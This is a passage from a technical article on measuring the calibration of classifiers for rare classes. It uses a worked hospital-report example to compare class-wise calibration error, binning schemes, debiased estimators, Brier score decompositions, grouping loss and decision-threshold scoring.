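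As with the constant-95% model, the many easy negatives dominate the class error for C. If a model gives C a probability of 0 on every report, all 10,000 reports fall into one bin, where the average probability is 0 and the observed frequency is 0.01, so the class error is only 0.01. A model that always gives a class a probability of 0 has a class error equal to that class's share of the data, so the error is smaller for rarer classes.

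| Probability for C | Class error for C |
|---|---|
| 0% on every report | 0.0100 |
| 95% if labelled C, otherwise 2.5% | 0.0196 |
| 95% if labelled C, otherwise 0.7% | 0.0018 |
| 60% if labelled C, otherwise 0.7% | 0.0000 |

The model that rules out all the medication errors scores better than the model in the second row, which finds 30 of them but overstates the risk on the other 9,950 reports by 1.8 percentage points. The model in the third row scores very well even though its 95% confidence is 35 percentage points too high when it predicts C.

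The problem gets worse with more classes. A class's calibration error can't exceed the average probability the model gives that class plus the class's share of the data. Each of these adds up to 1 over all classes, so the class errors add up to at most 2. With *K* classes, their mean, the class-wise ECE, is therefore at most 2/*K*. With 1,000 classes, no model can have a class-wise ECE above 0.002. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that tiny probabilities can "wash out the calibration score" when there are many classes.

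They call the version with equal-width bins "static calibration error". According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program gives that name to a different metric, which pools the probabilities of all classes before measuring the gaps. For the constant-95% model in the second row, the pool contains 10,000 probabilities of 0.95, of which 9,500 are for the correct class, and 20,000 probabilities of 0.025, of which 500 are for the correct class. Both fractions equal the predicted probabilities, so the pooled error is 0.

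### Equal-width bins, equal-count bins and cut-offs

*Equal-width bins* divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. For a rare class, most cases land in the lowest interval and the others contain few or none. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside an interval. In an example from Nixon and colleagues, 450 predictions at 52% confidence are all wrong and 550 at 58% are all right. All of them fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 55.3% and the accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is 0.003. When the two groups are measured separately, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 0.465.

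*Equal-count bins* each hold the same number of cases, so they are narrow where there are many predictions. Nixon and colleagues compared how consistently different scores ranked recalibration methods as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so they recommend equal-count bins. They also note that these bins can become very wide where predictions are sparse.

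Equal-count bins can hide miscalibration in a rare class. Ten such bins of the hospital's reports hold 1,000 each, so the 50 reports labelled C share the top bin with 950 others. For the constant-95% model, the average probability in this bin is 7.1%. If the other 950 reports include a proportional share of the remaining medication errors, about 7, the observed frequency is 3.7%. The gap is now 3.5 points instead of 35, but the class error is still 0.0196.

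In a clinical application, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports calibration error with equal-count bins separately for the positive and negative classes. The error is substantially higher for the positive class, which is the minority. This difference is evidence of miscalibration only if the examples are split by predicted class, because splitting by true class also penalises uncertainty, as the stratified Brier scores do.

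A *cut-off* removes the easy negatives by leaving out all probabilities below some value, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The result can depend almost entirely on the cut-off chosen. A cut-off of 0.01 keeps all the constant-95% model's reports and gives a class error of 0.0196. A cut-off of 0.03 keeps only the 50 reports labelled C and gives a class error of 0.35. The model that always gives C a probability of 0 has no reports left to measure, so the score doesn't reflect the 100 medication errors it missed.

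ECE measures absolute gaps under all of these schemes. Nixon and colleagues point out that for a rare disease, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 may matter much more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301. The first is a tenfold error in the risk, but ECE counts it as a gap of 0.009.

Measuring calibration error separately for each predicted class, rather than over all predictions together, can change conclusions about which methods work. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a network by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The confidence error fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, when they pooled the classes, but by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181, when they measured each predicted class separately.

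### Separate bins for predicted positives and negatives

Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, propose a scheme that keeps all the cases but stops the easy negatives from dominating. They work on text classification with several labels per case, where a news article can have several topics. The classifier gives each label its own probability, and assigns every label with a probability of at least 0.5. For each label, the scheme works as follows:

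1. Separate the cases to which the classifier assigns the label from the cases to which it doesn't.
2. Divide each group into five equal-count bins.
3. If the smaller group can't fill five bins with at least five cases each, use fewer bins. If it has fewer than ten cases, use one bin for each group.
4. If the classifier never assigns the label, divide all the cases into ten equal-count bins.

The error is then a plain average over bins and over labels:

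$$\text{ECE}_{\text{ML}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{m=1}^{M_k}\bigl|\bar{y}_k(B_{k,m})-\bar{s}_k(B_{k,m})\bigr|$$

Here *M*ₖ is the number of bins for label *k*. The formula omits the weight |*B*|/*N*, so a bin of ten cases counts as much as a bin of 2,000. For the constant-95% model, the 50 reports labelled C form five bins of ten and the other 9,950 form five bins of 1,990, so each report labelled C counts 199 times as much as any other. If each bin of ten contains six medication errors, the gaps are 0.35 in the first five bins and 0.018 in the others, and the class error is 0.184 instead of 0.0196.

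The scheme doesn't help if the classifier never predicts the class. The model that always gives C a probability of 0 has ten bins of negatives, and its class error is still 0.01.

### Results for fine-tuned classifiers

Henning and colleagues tested the scheme on two datasets with many rare labels. RCV1 has about 800,000 news articles and 103 topics, with 3.2 topics per article on average. MIMIC-III has about 53,000 medical notes and 8,930 diagnosis and procedure codes, with 16 codes per note.

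On the MIMIC-III development data, 40% of the non-empty equal-width bins held ten cases or fewer, compared with 2% under the new scheme. On RCV1, the figures were 73% and 22%. With ordinary equal-count bins, measured error rose with label frequency on both datasets, so frequent labels appeared to be the worst calibrated, although models usually learn them better. The likely reason is that only one bin contains any positive predictions for a rare label, and that bin has little weight in the average.

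They then compared ways of fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, for the task. The table shows results on the 781,261 test articles of RCV1, with errors in percentage points. Frequent topics have at least 1,000 training articles and rare ones fewer than 100. The macro F1 here takes the hierarchy of topics into account.

| Training method | Macro F1 | Error, all topics | Error, frequent topics | Error, rare topics |
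|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Positives count double | 68.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Positives weighted by rarity | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling by 10% | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

*Focal loss* gives less weight to cases the model already gets right with confidence. It was the only one of these methods to improve both macro F1 and calibration. Three of the methods have a macro F1 of 68.7, but their errors on rare topics range from 6.3 to 11.8 points.

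Averaging over labels can bring the dilution back, as it does on MIMIC-III. BiomedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, had an overall calibration error of 3.6 points with focal loss, against 5.6 for PLM-ICD, a model designed for medical coding. Yet PLM-ICD was better calibrated on frequent codes (8.3 against 11.7) and medium-frequency codes (13.8 against 14.9), and its macro F1 was nearly twice as high. BiomedBERT had the lower overall error because 7,909 of the 8,930 codes are rare, and its error on those was 2.2 points, against 4.6 for PLM-ICD. A rare code applies to only about one of the 3,372 test notes on average, so a classifier that never assigns it has an error close to zero.

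### Results for large language models

Henning and colleagues also asked two large language models, Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion), to list the topics of 5,000 RCV1 articles, once without examples and once with similar training articles and their topics in the prompt, retrieved by a search system for each article. They measured confidence both by taking the probability of the first token (word or word fragment) the model generated for each topic and by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1. The ranges in the table cover both methods.

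| System | Macro F1 | Error, all topics | Error, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned with focal loss | 67.1 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.3, retrieved examples | 62.5 | 8.0 to 8.5 | 9.8 to 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5, retrieved examples | 62.3 to 62.8 | 8.2 to 9.8 | 10.8 to 12.5 |
| Llama-3.3, no examples | 42.8 to 46.1 | 19.7 to 22.0 | 24.2 to 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5, no examples | 38.5 to 39.0 | 24.7 to 28.3 | 32.0 to 34.4 |

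Retrieved examples cut the calibration error by more than half. Neither way of obtaining confidences was consistently better. Without retrieved examples, asking for a numerical confidence worked better for Llama-3.3 and worse for Qwen2.5.

Henning and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned classifiers are the better choice when there is enough training data. They also run much faster. Llama-3.3 with retrieved examples took about 41 hours for the 5,000 articles, while HiDEC, a fine-tuned classifier built for topic hierarchies, took 15 seconds.

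The difference in calibration between fine-tuned classifiers and language models given examples is less certain. The order was reversed on the 2,315 development articles, which the researchers had also used to tune the retrieval. There, the best language model had a calibration error of 7.1 points and the best fine-tuned classifier had 8.6. Both language models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

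### What carries over to one label per case

The argument about easy negatives also applies when each case has exactly one class, because each class treated one-vs-rest is a yes/no problem with few positives. However, a cutoff of 0.5 no longer separates positive from negative predictions. With three classes, a report with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 for A, B and C gets the label C. Separating the reports by hard label puts it among the positive predictions for C.

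The positive bins then measure top-label calibration for C, and the negative bins measure calibration of the probabilities that C gets when the classifier predicts another class. The formula averages the two errors, so the result doesn't show which set of probabilities is wrong. In the hospital example, 0.35 and 0.018 are more informative separately than as their average, 0.184. The sizes of the errors on news topics and medical codes don't carry over to multi-class classification, because those classifiers give each label a separate probability and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

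### Wide bins hide error and small bins invent it

Wide bins can hide much of the calibration error. For a recalibrated network on ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. They could use many bins because they had 25,000 images for this measurement.

When a class has few cases, using more bins inflates the measured calibration error. Suppose the hospital had 50 perfectly calibrated predictions of C with probabilities near 60%, and split them into ten bins of five. In a bin of five, the observed frequency can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and it equals 60% only about 35% of the time. By chance alone, the observed frequency differs from 60% by an average of 17 percentage points.

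| Bins for 50 calibrated predictions near 60% | Average error from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 bin of 50 | 0.055 |
| 5 bins of 10 | 0.12 |
| 10 bins of 5 | 0.17 |
| 50 bins of 1 | 0.48 |

The chance error in a bin of *n* cases is roughly 0.8 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the true frequency. If the 9,290 reports labelled A were perfectly calibrated near 96%, the measured error over ten bins would be only about 0.005. Class C would then appear about thirty times worse calibrated than class A, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

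*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias grows as a model approaches perfect calibration. If the true gap is zero, any chance deviation raises the measured absolute gap, but if the true gap is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. For the hospital's 50 reports with a stated confidence of 95% and a true precision of 60%, ten bins of five would give an average error of 0.358, barely above the true 0.35. Small bins are therefore mainly a problem when judging well-calibrated models, including those just recalibrated.

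*V-ECE* tested 17 estimators of calibration error for yes/no problems. The labels were drawn at random from known probabilities, so the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same cases to find the observed frequencies and to measure their gaps from the predicted probabilities overstated the average absolute gap in 69 to 98% of trials.

The same effect may explain why Henning and colleagues found that focal loss helped on rare topics in a large test set but not in a small sample. On the full RCV1 test set, where a rare topic applies to about 1,600 articles on average, focal loss reduced the error on rare topics from 8.3 to 6.3 points. In the sample of 5,000 articles, where a rare topic applies to only about 11, the error was 7.8 points without focal loss and 8.1 with it.

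### What 50 reports can show

A rare class calls for an interval as well as an estimate. For the precision of C, which is 60% on 50 reports, the 95% interval consists of the true precisions *p* for which a result of 60% would not be surprising:

$$|0.60 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

Solving for *p* gives about 46% to 72%. This is the Wilson interval, and it assumes that the reports are independent of one another.

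The interval is 26 points wide, but it excludes the stated confidence of 95%. If that figure were accurate, the chance of finding 30 or fewer medication errors would be about one in ten trillion.

A stated confidence of 70% lies inside the interval, so the 50 reports can't rule it out. If the true precision were 60%, a test on 50 reports would reject a stated 70% only about one time in three. The hospital would need about 370 reports labelled C to narrow the interval to about five points on either side of 60%. The classifier assigns that label to one report in 200, so the hospital would have to find the true type of about 74,000 reports.

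No simple formula gives a confidence interval for a score that combines many bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes the usual alternative, *bootstrapping*, which resamples the dataset with replacement many times and computes the score on each sample. The spread of these scores shows how uncertain the original score is, but bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias from small bins.

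### Debiased estimates

The *debiased estimator* subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin. Meteorologists introduced it for the squared gap, and Kumar and colleagues analysed how many cases it needs:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[(\bar{s}_m-\bar{y}_m)^2-\frac{\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

For the 50 calibrated predictions in ten bins of five, chance produces an average squared gap of 0.24/5 = 0.048. The average correction is also 0.048, so the estimated squared error is zero on average. For the constant-95% model, all 50 predictions fall in one bin, the squared gap is 0.1225, and the correction is 0.0049. Subtracting the correction and taking the square root gives an estimated error of 0.343, compared with 0.35 without the correction, so the correction hardly changes the estimate when the error is large.

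Kumar and colleagues prove that, without the correction, the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. With the correction, it grows only with the square root of the number of bins, because chance errors in different bins partly cancel. The correction is undefined for a bin with one case, can produce a negative estimate, and can't recover errors that cancel inside a wide bin. For the absolute gap, Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction without a guarantee.

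*V-ECE* avoids bins and uses different cases to find the direction of the error and to measure its size. A simplified version for C would split the 50 reports in half. If 95% seems too high based on the first half, the measured gap is how far the second half falls below 95%, counted as negative if the second half exceeds 95%. For a calibrated model, the direction found in the first half is only noise, so the measured gap is zero on average. For the constant-95% model, it is about 0.35. The actual method repeats this over five parts of the data and uses a model to learn the direction, which can vary across probabilities.

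On average, the method's estimate is no higher than the true calibration error, so it can miss part of the error. In tests on sets of 915 to 10,177 cases, the typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error for binary problems and 72% for multi-class problems, but only 37% and 30% of the true squared error. The researchers didn't test the method on individual rare classes. They prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in a very simple setting.

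*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) treats each class one-vs-rest and replaces the bins with a weighted average over cases with similar probabilities. The user still has to choose how wide a range of probabilities counts as similar, which involves the same compromise as choosing a bin width.

### Statistical tests of calibration

Calibration tests, such as the one Kull and colleagues ran with artificial labels, account for chance error. For 50 predictions near 60% in ten bins of five, the error with artificial labels would average 0.17 and exceed roughly 0.24 in one run out of twenty. An observed error of 0.20 would therefore be unremarkable, although it looks serious.

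Lane cautions against treating the test result as conclusive. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so a large enough sample will lead to rejection. For a majority class with 9,290 predictions, a test can reject a model over a gap too small to matter, while for a rare class it can accept one with a ten-point gap. If 1,000 calibrated classes were each tested at a 5% threshold, about 50 would also fail by chance.

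### Pooling classes of similar frequency

If classes are too small to measure separately, one can pool them with others of similar size. Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021), in *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, group a word-tagging model's tags by frequency and measure the calibration error in each group. They report that recalibrating each group separately spreads the improvement more evenly between common and rare tags. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) puts the 19 most frequent species, which make up half of the samples, in one group and all the others in a second.

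Pooling rare classes keeps the majority classes from masking the rare classes' calibration errors, but opposite errors within the pooled group can still cancel, as they did for Gupta and Ramdas's two patients.

Henning and colleagues instead compute the error for each label and then average within groups of similar frequency, so errors in different labels can't cancel. The average is more stable than any one label's error, but it is still biased upward because chance tends to increase each label's absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. For 36 calibrated classes with five predictions each near 60%, the average gap would still be about 0.17.

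## Why a calibrated class can still be poorly predicted

A model that gives every report a 0.01 probability of being a medication error (C) is calibrated for that class. If it also gives every report 0.90 for A and 0.09 for B, these probabilities match the class shares, so the model satisfies all four definitions of calibration, including the canonical one. Yet it labels every report A and finds none of the 100 medication errors. It fails because it does not discriminate between classes, and a larger test set or better bins would not reveal any calibration error.

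### Splitting the Brier score for one class

A proper score such as the Brier score responds to both properties, and a formula from weather forecasting separates them. Take class C one-vs-rest. Let *s* be a report's probability for C, *r* the fraction of medication errors among all reports with that same probability, and π the class share. Among reports with the same *s*, the average squared error is (*s* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Averaged over all reports, the second part equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of *r*, so

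$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-r)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(r-\pi)^2]}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the class share. Discrimination is the improvement from sorting cases into groups with different true rates, and miscalibration is the penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) use the same three-part split for any proper score.

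The table applies it to class C, with squared errors summed over the 10,000 reports to avoid long decimals.

| Probability for C | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on every report | 1.0 | 0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 1% on every report | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 95% if labelled C, otherwise 2.5% | 9.3 | 17.5 | 99.0 | 90.8 |
| 60% if labelled C, otherwise 0.7% | 0 | 17.5 | 99.0 | 81.5 |
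| 100% on medication errors, otherwise 0% | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0 |

The overconfident model in the third row has the worst calibration in the table, yet it scores better than the perfectly calibrated 1% forecast. Correcting its probabilities removes the 9.3 points of miscalibration and leaves discrimination at 17.5, about 18% of the maximum. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that, for a calibrated model, this percentage is the difference between the average probability given to members of the class and the average given to everyone else, here 18.5% and 0.8%.

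The score has to be split class by class because C contributes only about 5% of the total uncertainty (900 for A, 819 for B and 99 for C). Prati and Johari decompose the score label by label for this reason. Their decomposition shows which labels have poor probabilities and which are hard to tell apart from the rest.

### What recalibration cannot add

A recalibration method that keeps the cases in the same order can't improve discrimination. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that, apart from ties, thresholding the new probabilities can produce the same sets of yes/no decisions as thresholding the old ones. *AUC*, the probability that a random member of the class gets a higher score than a random non-member, also stays the same.

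Better calibration does not necessarily bring better discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes the recalibration of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Recalibration improved every strictly proper score but not discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) compares many classifiers and reports that logistic regression and support vector machines had well-calibrated probabilities but ranked only 15th to 17th on AUC.

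Recalibration can also make discrimination worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Gupta and Ramdas on two image collections. They had found that *histogram binning*, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, gave the lowest class-wise calibration error. Gupta and Ramdas applied it to each class separately and did not rescale the results to add up to 1. They reported neither accuracy nor a proper score for that comparison.

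Resin split the Brier score of seven networks by class. The CIFAR-100 figures below are averages over classes and networks. They are on the same scale as the hospital's because each of the 100 classes has a 1% share, the same as medication errors.

| Recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Total squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 70.2 | 32.7 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.3 | 12.8 | 86.5 | 48.3% |
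| Histogram binning, rescaled to sum to 1 | 3.6 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 3.3 | 70.3 | 32.0 | 77.3% |

Isotonic regression fits frequencies that never decrease as the original probability increases. Its smoothed version improved calibration slightly and kept all of the discrimination. Histogram binning nearly eliminated miscalibration but lost more than four fifths of the discrimination.

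Histogram binning could cause this in the hospital's reports. With ten equal-count bins, the 50 reports labelled C share the top bin with 950 others, so all 1,000 would get a probability of about 3.7%. That probability is calibrated, but discrimination would fall from 17.5 to 0.8. Resin's images come from classes of equal size, so his results show how a 1% share affects binning, but not what happens when the network was also trained on unequal classes.

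*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) makes the general point that trivial recalibration methods can look state-of-the-art unless researchers also report a score such as log loss.

### Four well-calibrated models that had learned almost nothing

Training can unintentionally produce the same result as the constant forecast. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained small neural networks on artificial data with ten classes. The largest class had 30 times as many training cases as the smallest, while the test classes were roughly equal in size. Sarkar compared standard log loss and three new losses against methods designed for imbalanced classes, and ran each five times.

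| Training loss | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.164 | 0.042 | 0.898 |
| Sarkar's three new losses | 0.162 to 0.163 | 0.035 to 0.037 | 0.898 |
| Logit adjustment (corrects for training class shares) | 0.629 | 0.051 | 0.517 |
| LDAM (margins that depend on the class) | 0.613 | 0.376 | 0.719 |

The four models that barely beat guessing rank best on expected calibration error (ECE). Their scores are close to those of a constant 10% forecast for every class, which would have a Brier score of 0.900 and a balanced accuracy of 0.10, so their predictions were nearly uniform. Their confidence and accuracy were both low, so the gap between them was small. Checking each class separately would not have revealed the problem, because a constant 10% forecast for ten equally common classes is also class-wise calibrated.

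The way training ended may be part of the cause. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest log loss on class-balanced validation data. As a network learns the skewed class shares of its training data, its loss on balanced data can rise, which would favour a very early version. The experiment is small and artificial, so it gives little evidence of how often real networks fail this way, but it shows that a low ECE can't rule the failure out.

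### One probability for two kinds of case

Even a calibrated model with good discrimination can give the wrong probability to most cases in a class. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 60%. Some may belong to a group in which everyone has cancer, and others to a group in which only 20% do.

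The 50 hospital reports labelled C could have the same problem. Suppose that 25 came from the pharmacy, 24 of them medication errors, and 25 came from the wards, 6 of them medication errors. A probability of 60% is calibrated for the 50 reports together, but it is 36 percentage points too low for the pharmacy reports and 36 too high for the ward reports. A reliability diagram for class C would show neither error because it groups reports only by their predicted probability.

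Researchers call the resulting loss the *grouping loss*. With *p* for the probability of a medication error given everything the model could know about the report, the Brier score splits as

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-r)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

For the 50 reports, the grouping loss is 50 × 0.36² = 6.5. A model that distinguished the pharmacy's reports from the wards' would raise discrimination from 17.5 to 24.0 and lower the total squared error from 81.5 to 75.0. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, recalibration reduces only the miscalibration term. Reducing the grouping loss requires a score that retains more information about each case, and reducing the last term requires better data.

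Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes *p*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by putting cases with similar scores in a bin, dividing the bin into regions by the cases' features, and comparing how often the class occurs in each region. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses differences within regions. They also have to subtract the differences that arise only because scores vary within a bin. They found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, especially when the new data differed from the training data.

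### Searching for hidden regions

We would compare the pharmacy with the wards only if we already suspected that the source of a report matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for miscalibrated regions without a list of groups to test. Their method starts from each case's *residual*, the outcome (0 or 1) minus the stated confidence. A single residual is mostly noise, but the average over similar cases shows whether the model is too confident about them.

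The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. The method trains a neural network to place cases on a map so that the average residual in each neighbourhood is as far from zero as possible. If cases with opposite errors lie side by side, their residuals cancel, so the training pushes them apart. The network could meet this objective trivially by giving every case its own neighbourhood, so the method penalises neighbourhoods that hold too few cases.

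In a test with 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect even though one cluster was overconfident, one was underconfident and only the third was calibrated. The method's estimates of the local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then examined twelve language models on four collections of questions, giving 48 combinations. The method found one overconfident and one underconfident region, and in 18 combinations the worse of the two had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall error. Those regions contained 41% of the test cases on average. Correcting the confidence locally reduced the error in both kinds of region. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the confidence, reduced the overall error but often worsened calibration for cases that were already well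 calibrated.

The study covers yes/no outcomes and leaves multi-class problems to future work. It also relies on averaging over many neighbours, which is a serious obstacle for a rare class. The hospital has 50 reports labelled C, and an automatic search through so few would find patterns in the noise. It is more realistic to compare two or three groups that staff have chosen in advance.

### From a probability to a decision

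How much this matters depends on what the hospital does with the probability. Suppose staff decide whether to open each report for review. Opening a report that is not a medication error has a loss of 1, missing a medication error has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have no loss. If the probability of a medication error is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for opening the report and 9*p* for leaving it. The two are equal at *p* = 0.10, so staff should open every report with a probability above 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. Unlike the threshold that maximises F1, it does not depend on the other reports in the batch.

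Suppose the model assigns a 5% probability of medication error to a group of reports, 15% of which are medication errors. Staff leave them unopened, for an average loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 per report. Opening them would have given an average loss of 0.85, so the error in the probability adds 0.50 per report.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If the predicted probability and the true rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold, the loss per case is the sum of the two costs times the distance from the true rate to the threshold, here 10 × 0.05. If they lie on the same side, the loss is zero, however large the miscalibration. A model that assigned 60% to the same reports would be off by 45 points but cause no loss.

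The hospital model's overconfidence is harmless at a threshold of 10%, because correcting its 95% to 60% and its 2.5% to 0.7% would leave each forecast on the same side of the threshold. Staff would open 50 reports, 20 of them false alarms, and miss 70 medication errors, for a total loss of 20 + 70 × 9 = 650. With the perfectly calibrated 1% forecast, they would open none, for a loss of 900. But if a miss counted 49 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would be 2%, and the model's 2.5% would lead staff to open the other 9,950 reports as well. Opening them would add a loss of 9,880, compared with 70 × 49 = 3,430 for leaving them closed.

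Grouping loss also matters only near the decision threshold. With a threshold of 10%, staff should open both the pharmacy's reports (96% medication errors) and the wards' (24%), so giving both 60% confidence does no harm. If opening a report unnecessarily is as bad as missing a medication error, the threshold is 50%. Opening all 50 reports then leads to 20 mistakes, while opening only the pharmacy's would lead to 7.

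### Scoring by consequences

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that evaluation should follow from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. They used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, while fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

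A hospital may not know exactly how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. The Brier score allows for this by weighting all decision thresholds equally, but medical statisticians have objected that these include some no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range of thresholds. Their score is the Brier score calculated after moving any probability outside the range to its nearest end, minus the score of a perfect forecast treated the same way. Zhu and colleagues' weighted Brier score also concentrates on the relevant thresholds, but it needs a whole distribution of weights, while Flores and colleagues' score needs only the two ends of the range.

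The table shows the average loss for class C over two ranges of the threshold *c*. The loss at each threshold is summed over the 10,000 reports, with each false alarm adding *c* and each miss adding 1 − *c*.

| Probability for C | Thresholds 5% to 20% | Thresholds 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every report | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| 95% if labelled C, otherwise 2.5% | 63.8 | 148.5 |
| 60% if labelled C, otherwise 0.7% | 63.8 | 69.3 |

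Recalibrating the overconfident model does not help in the higher range. In the lower range, where a miss is 49 to 99 times as serious as a false alarm, the overconfident model does worse than the forecast that gives every report the same probability.

The ranking of real models can also change with the range of thresholds used to score them. Guidelines on preventive treatment for breast cancer set the risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. When Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, the one tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score when only thresholds in that range counted. Their method covers only yes/no decisions made independently for each case. If a hospital could review exactly 50 reports a month, the decision to review one would depend on the others, and for such cases they recommend scores based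 on ranking.

### The case for a single number

Contests and leaderboards need one number per model, as Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge, and developers often don't know who will use a model or how serious its errors will be. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (Li, 2024) argues for AUC. Li used data on 6,214 people arrested in Florida to make 156 versions in which the share of reoffenders ranged from about 8% to 83%. Of 18 scores for five models and a random guesser, AUC varied least, both in its values and in how it ranked the models. Li argues that a score that changes only because the class share changes does not measure the model.

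This is an advantage when the class share differs from place to place, but a stable ranking can still be the wrong one for a given use. In an example from Baranovski, a lender can fund three of ten applicants, and five of the ten would repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72, yet A's top three include a defaulter and B's do not. A's higher AUC comes from its ranking further down the list, where the lender makes no loans. AUC also doesn't measure calibration. For class C, it is 0.649 for both the overconfident hospital model and the corrected one, although their costs differ by a factor of two at thresholds of 1% to 2%.

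David Hand objected in 2009 that AUC, read as an average over costs, weights the possible costs differently for each model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) concludes that two people who train models on the same data get averages that can't be compared. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that AUC treats all models alike if one assumes that users act on a random fraction of cases. Baranovski finds both readings correct. Which one applies depends on whether the user has a fixed capacity or a fixed view of the costs.

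A proper score is the better single metric when the probabilities themselves will guide decisions, but choosing one also means choosing how to weight the decision thresholds. Log loss puts more weight than the Brier score on thresholds near 0 and 1. Summed over the hospital's reports, log loss is 570 for the overconfident model and 560 for the constant 1% forecast, so the constant forecast does better on log loss, while the overconfident model does better on the Brier score.

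Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest plotting a model's average loss at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy curve. If one model's curve is nowhere above another's, it is at least as good under every proper score, so any one of those scores is enough to rank the two. The corrected hospital model's curve is nowhere above that of the overconfident model or the constant forecast. The curves of those two cross, so their ranking depends on which thresholds the hospital might use.

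## How class imbalance and resampling distort probabilities

Training can distort a model's probabilities for a rare class because the model has too few cases of the class to learn from, or because the people training it changed the class proportions to help it detect the class. These two causes produce different errors, which need different repairs.

### Learning from few minority cases

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analyse a classifier that predicts the minority class when a weighted sum of a case's features, plus a constant, is above zero. The last layer of a neural network usually works this way. They assume two classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means, and about as many features as training cases.

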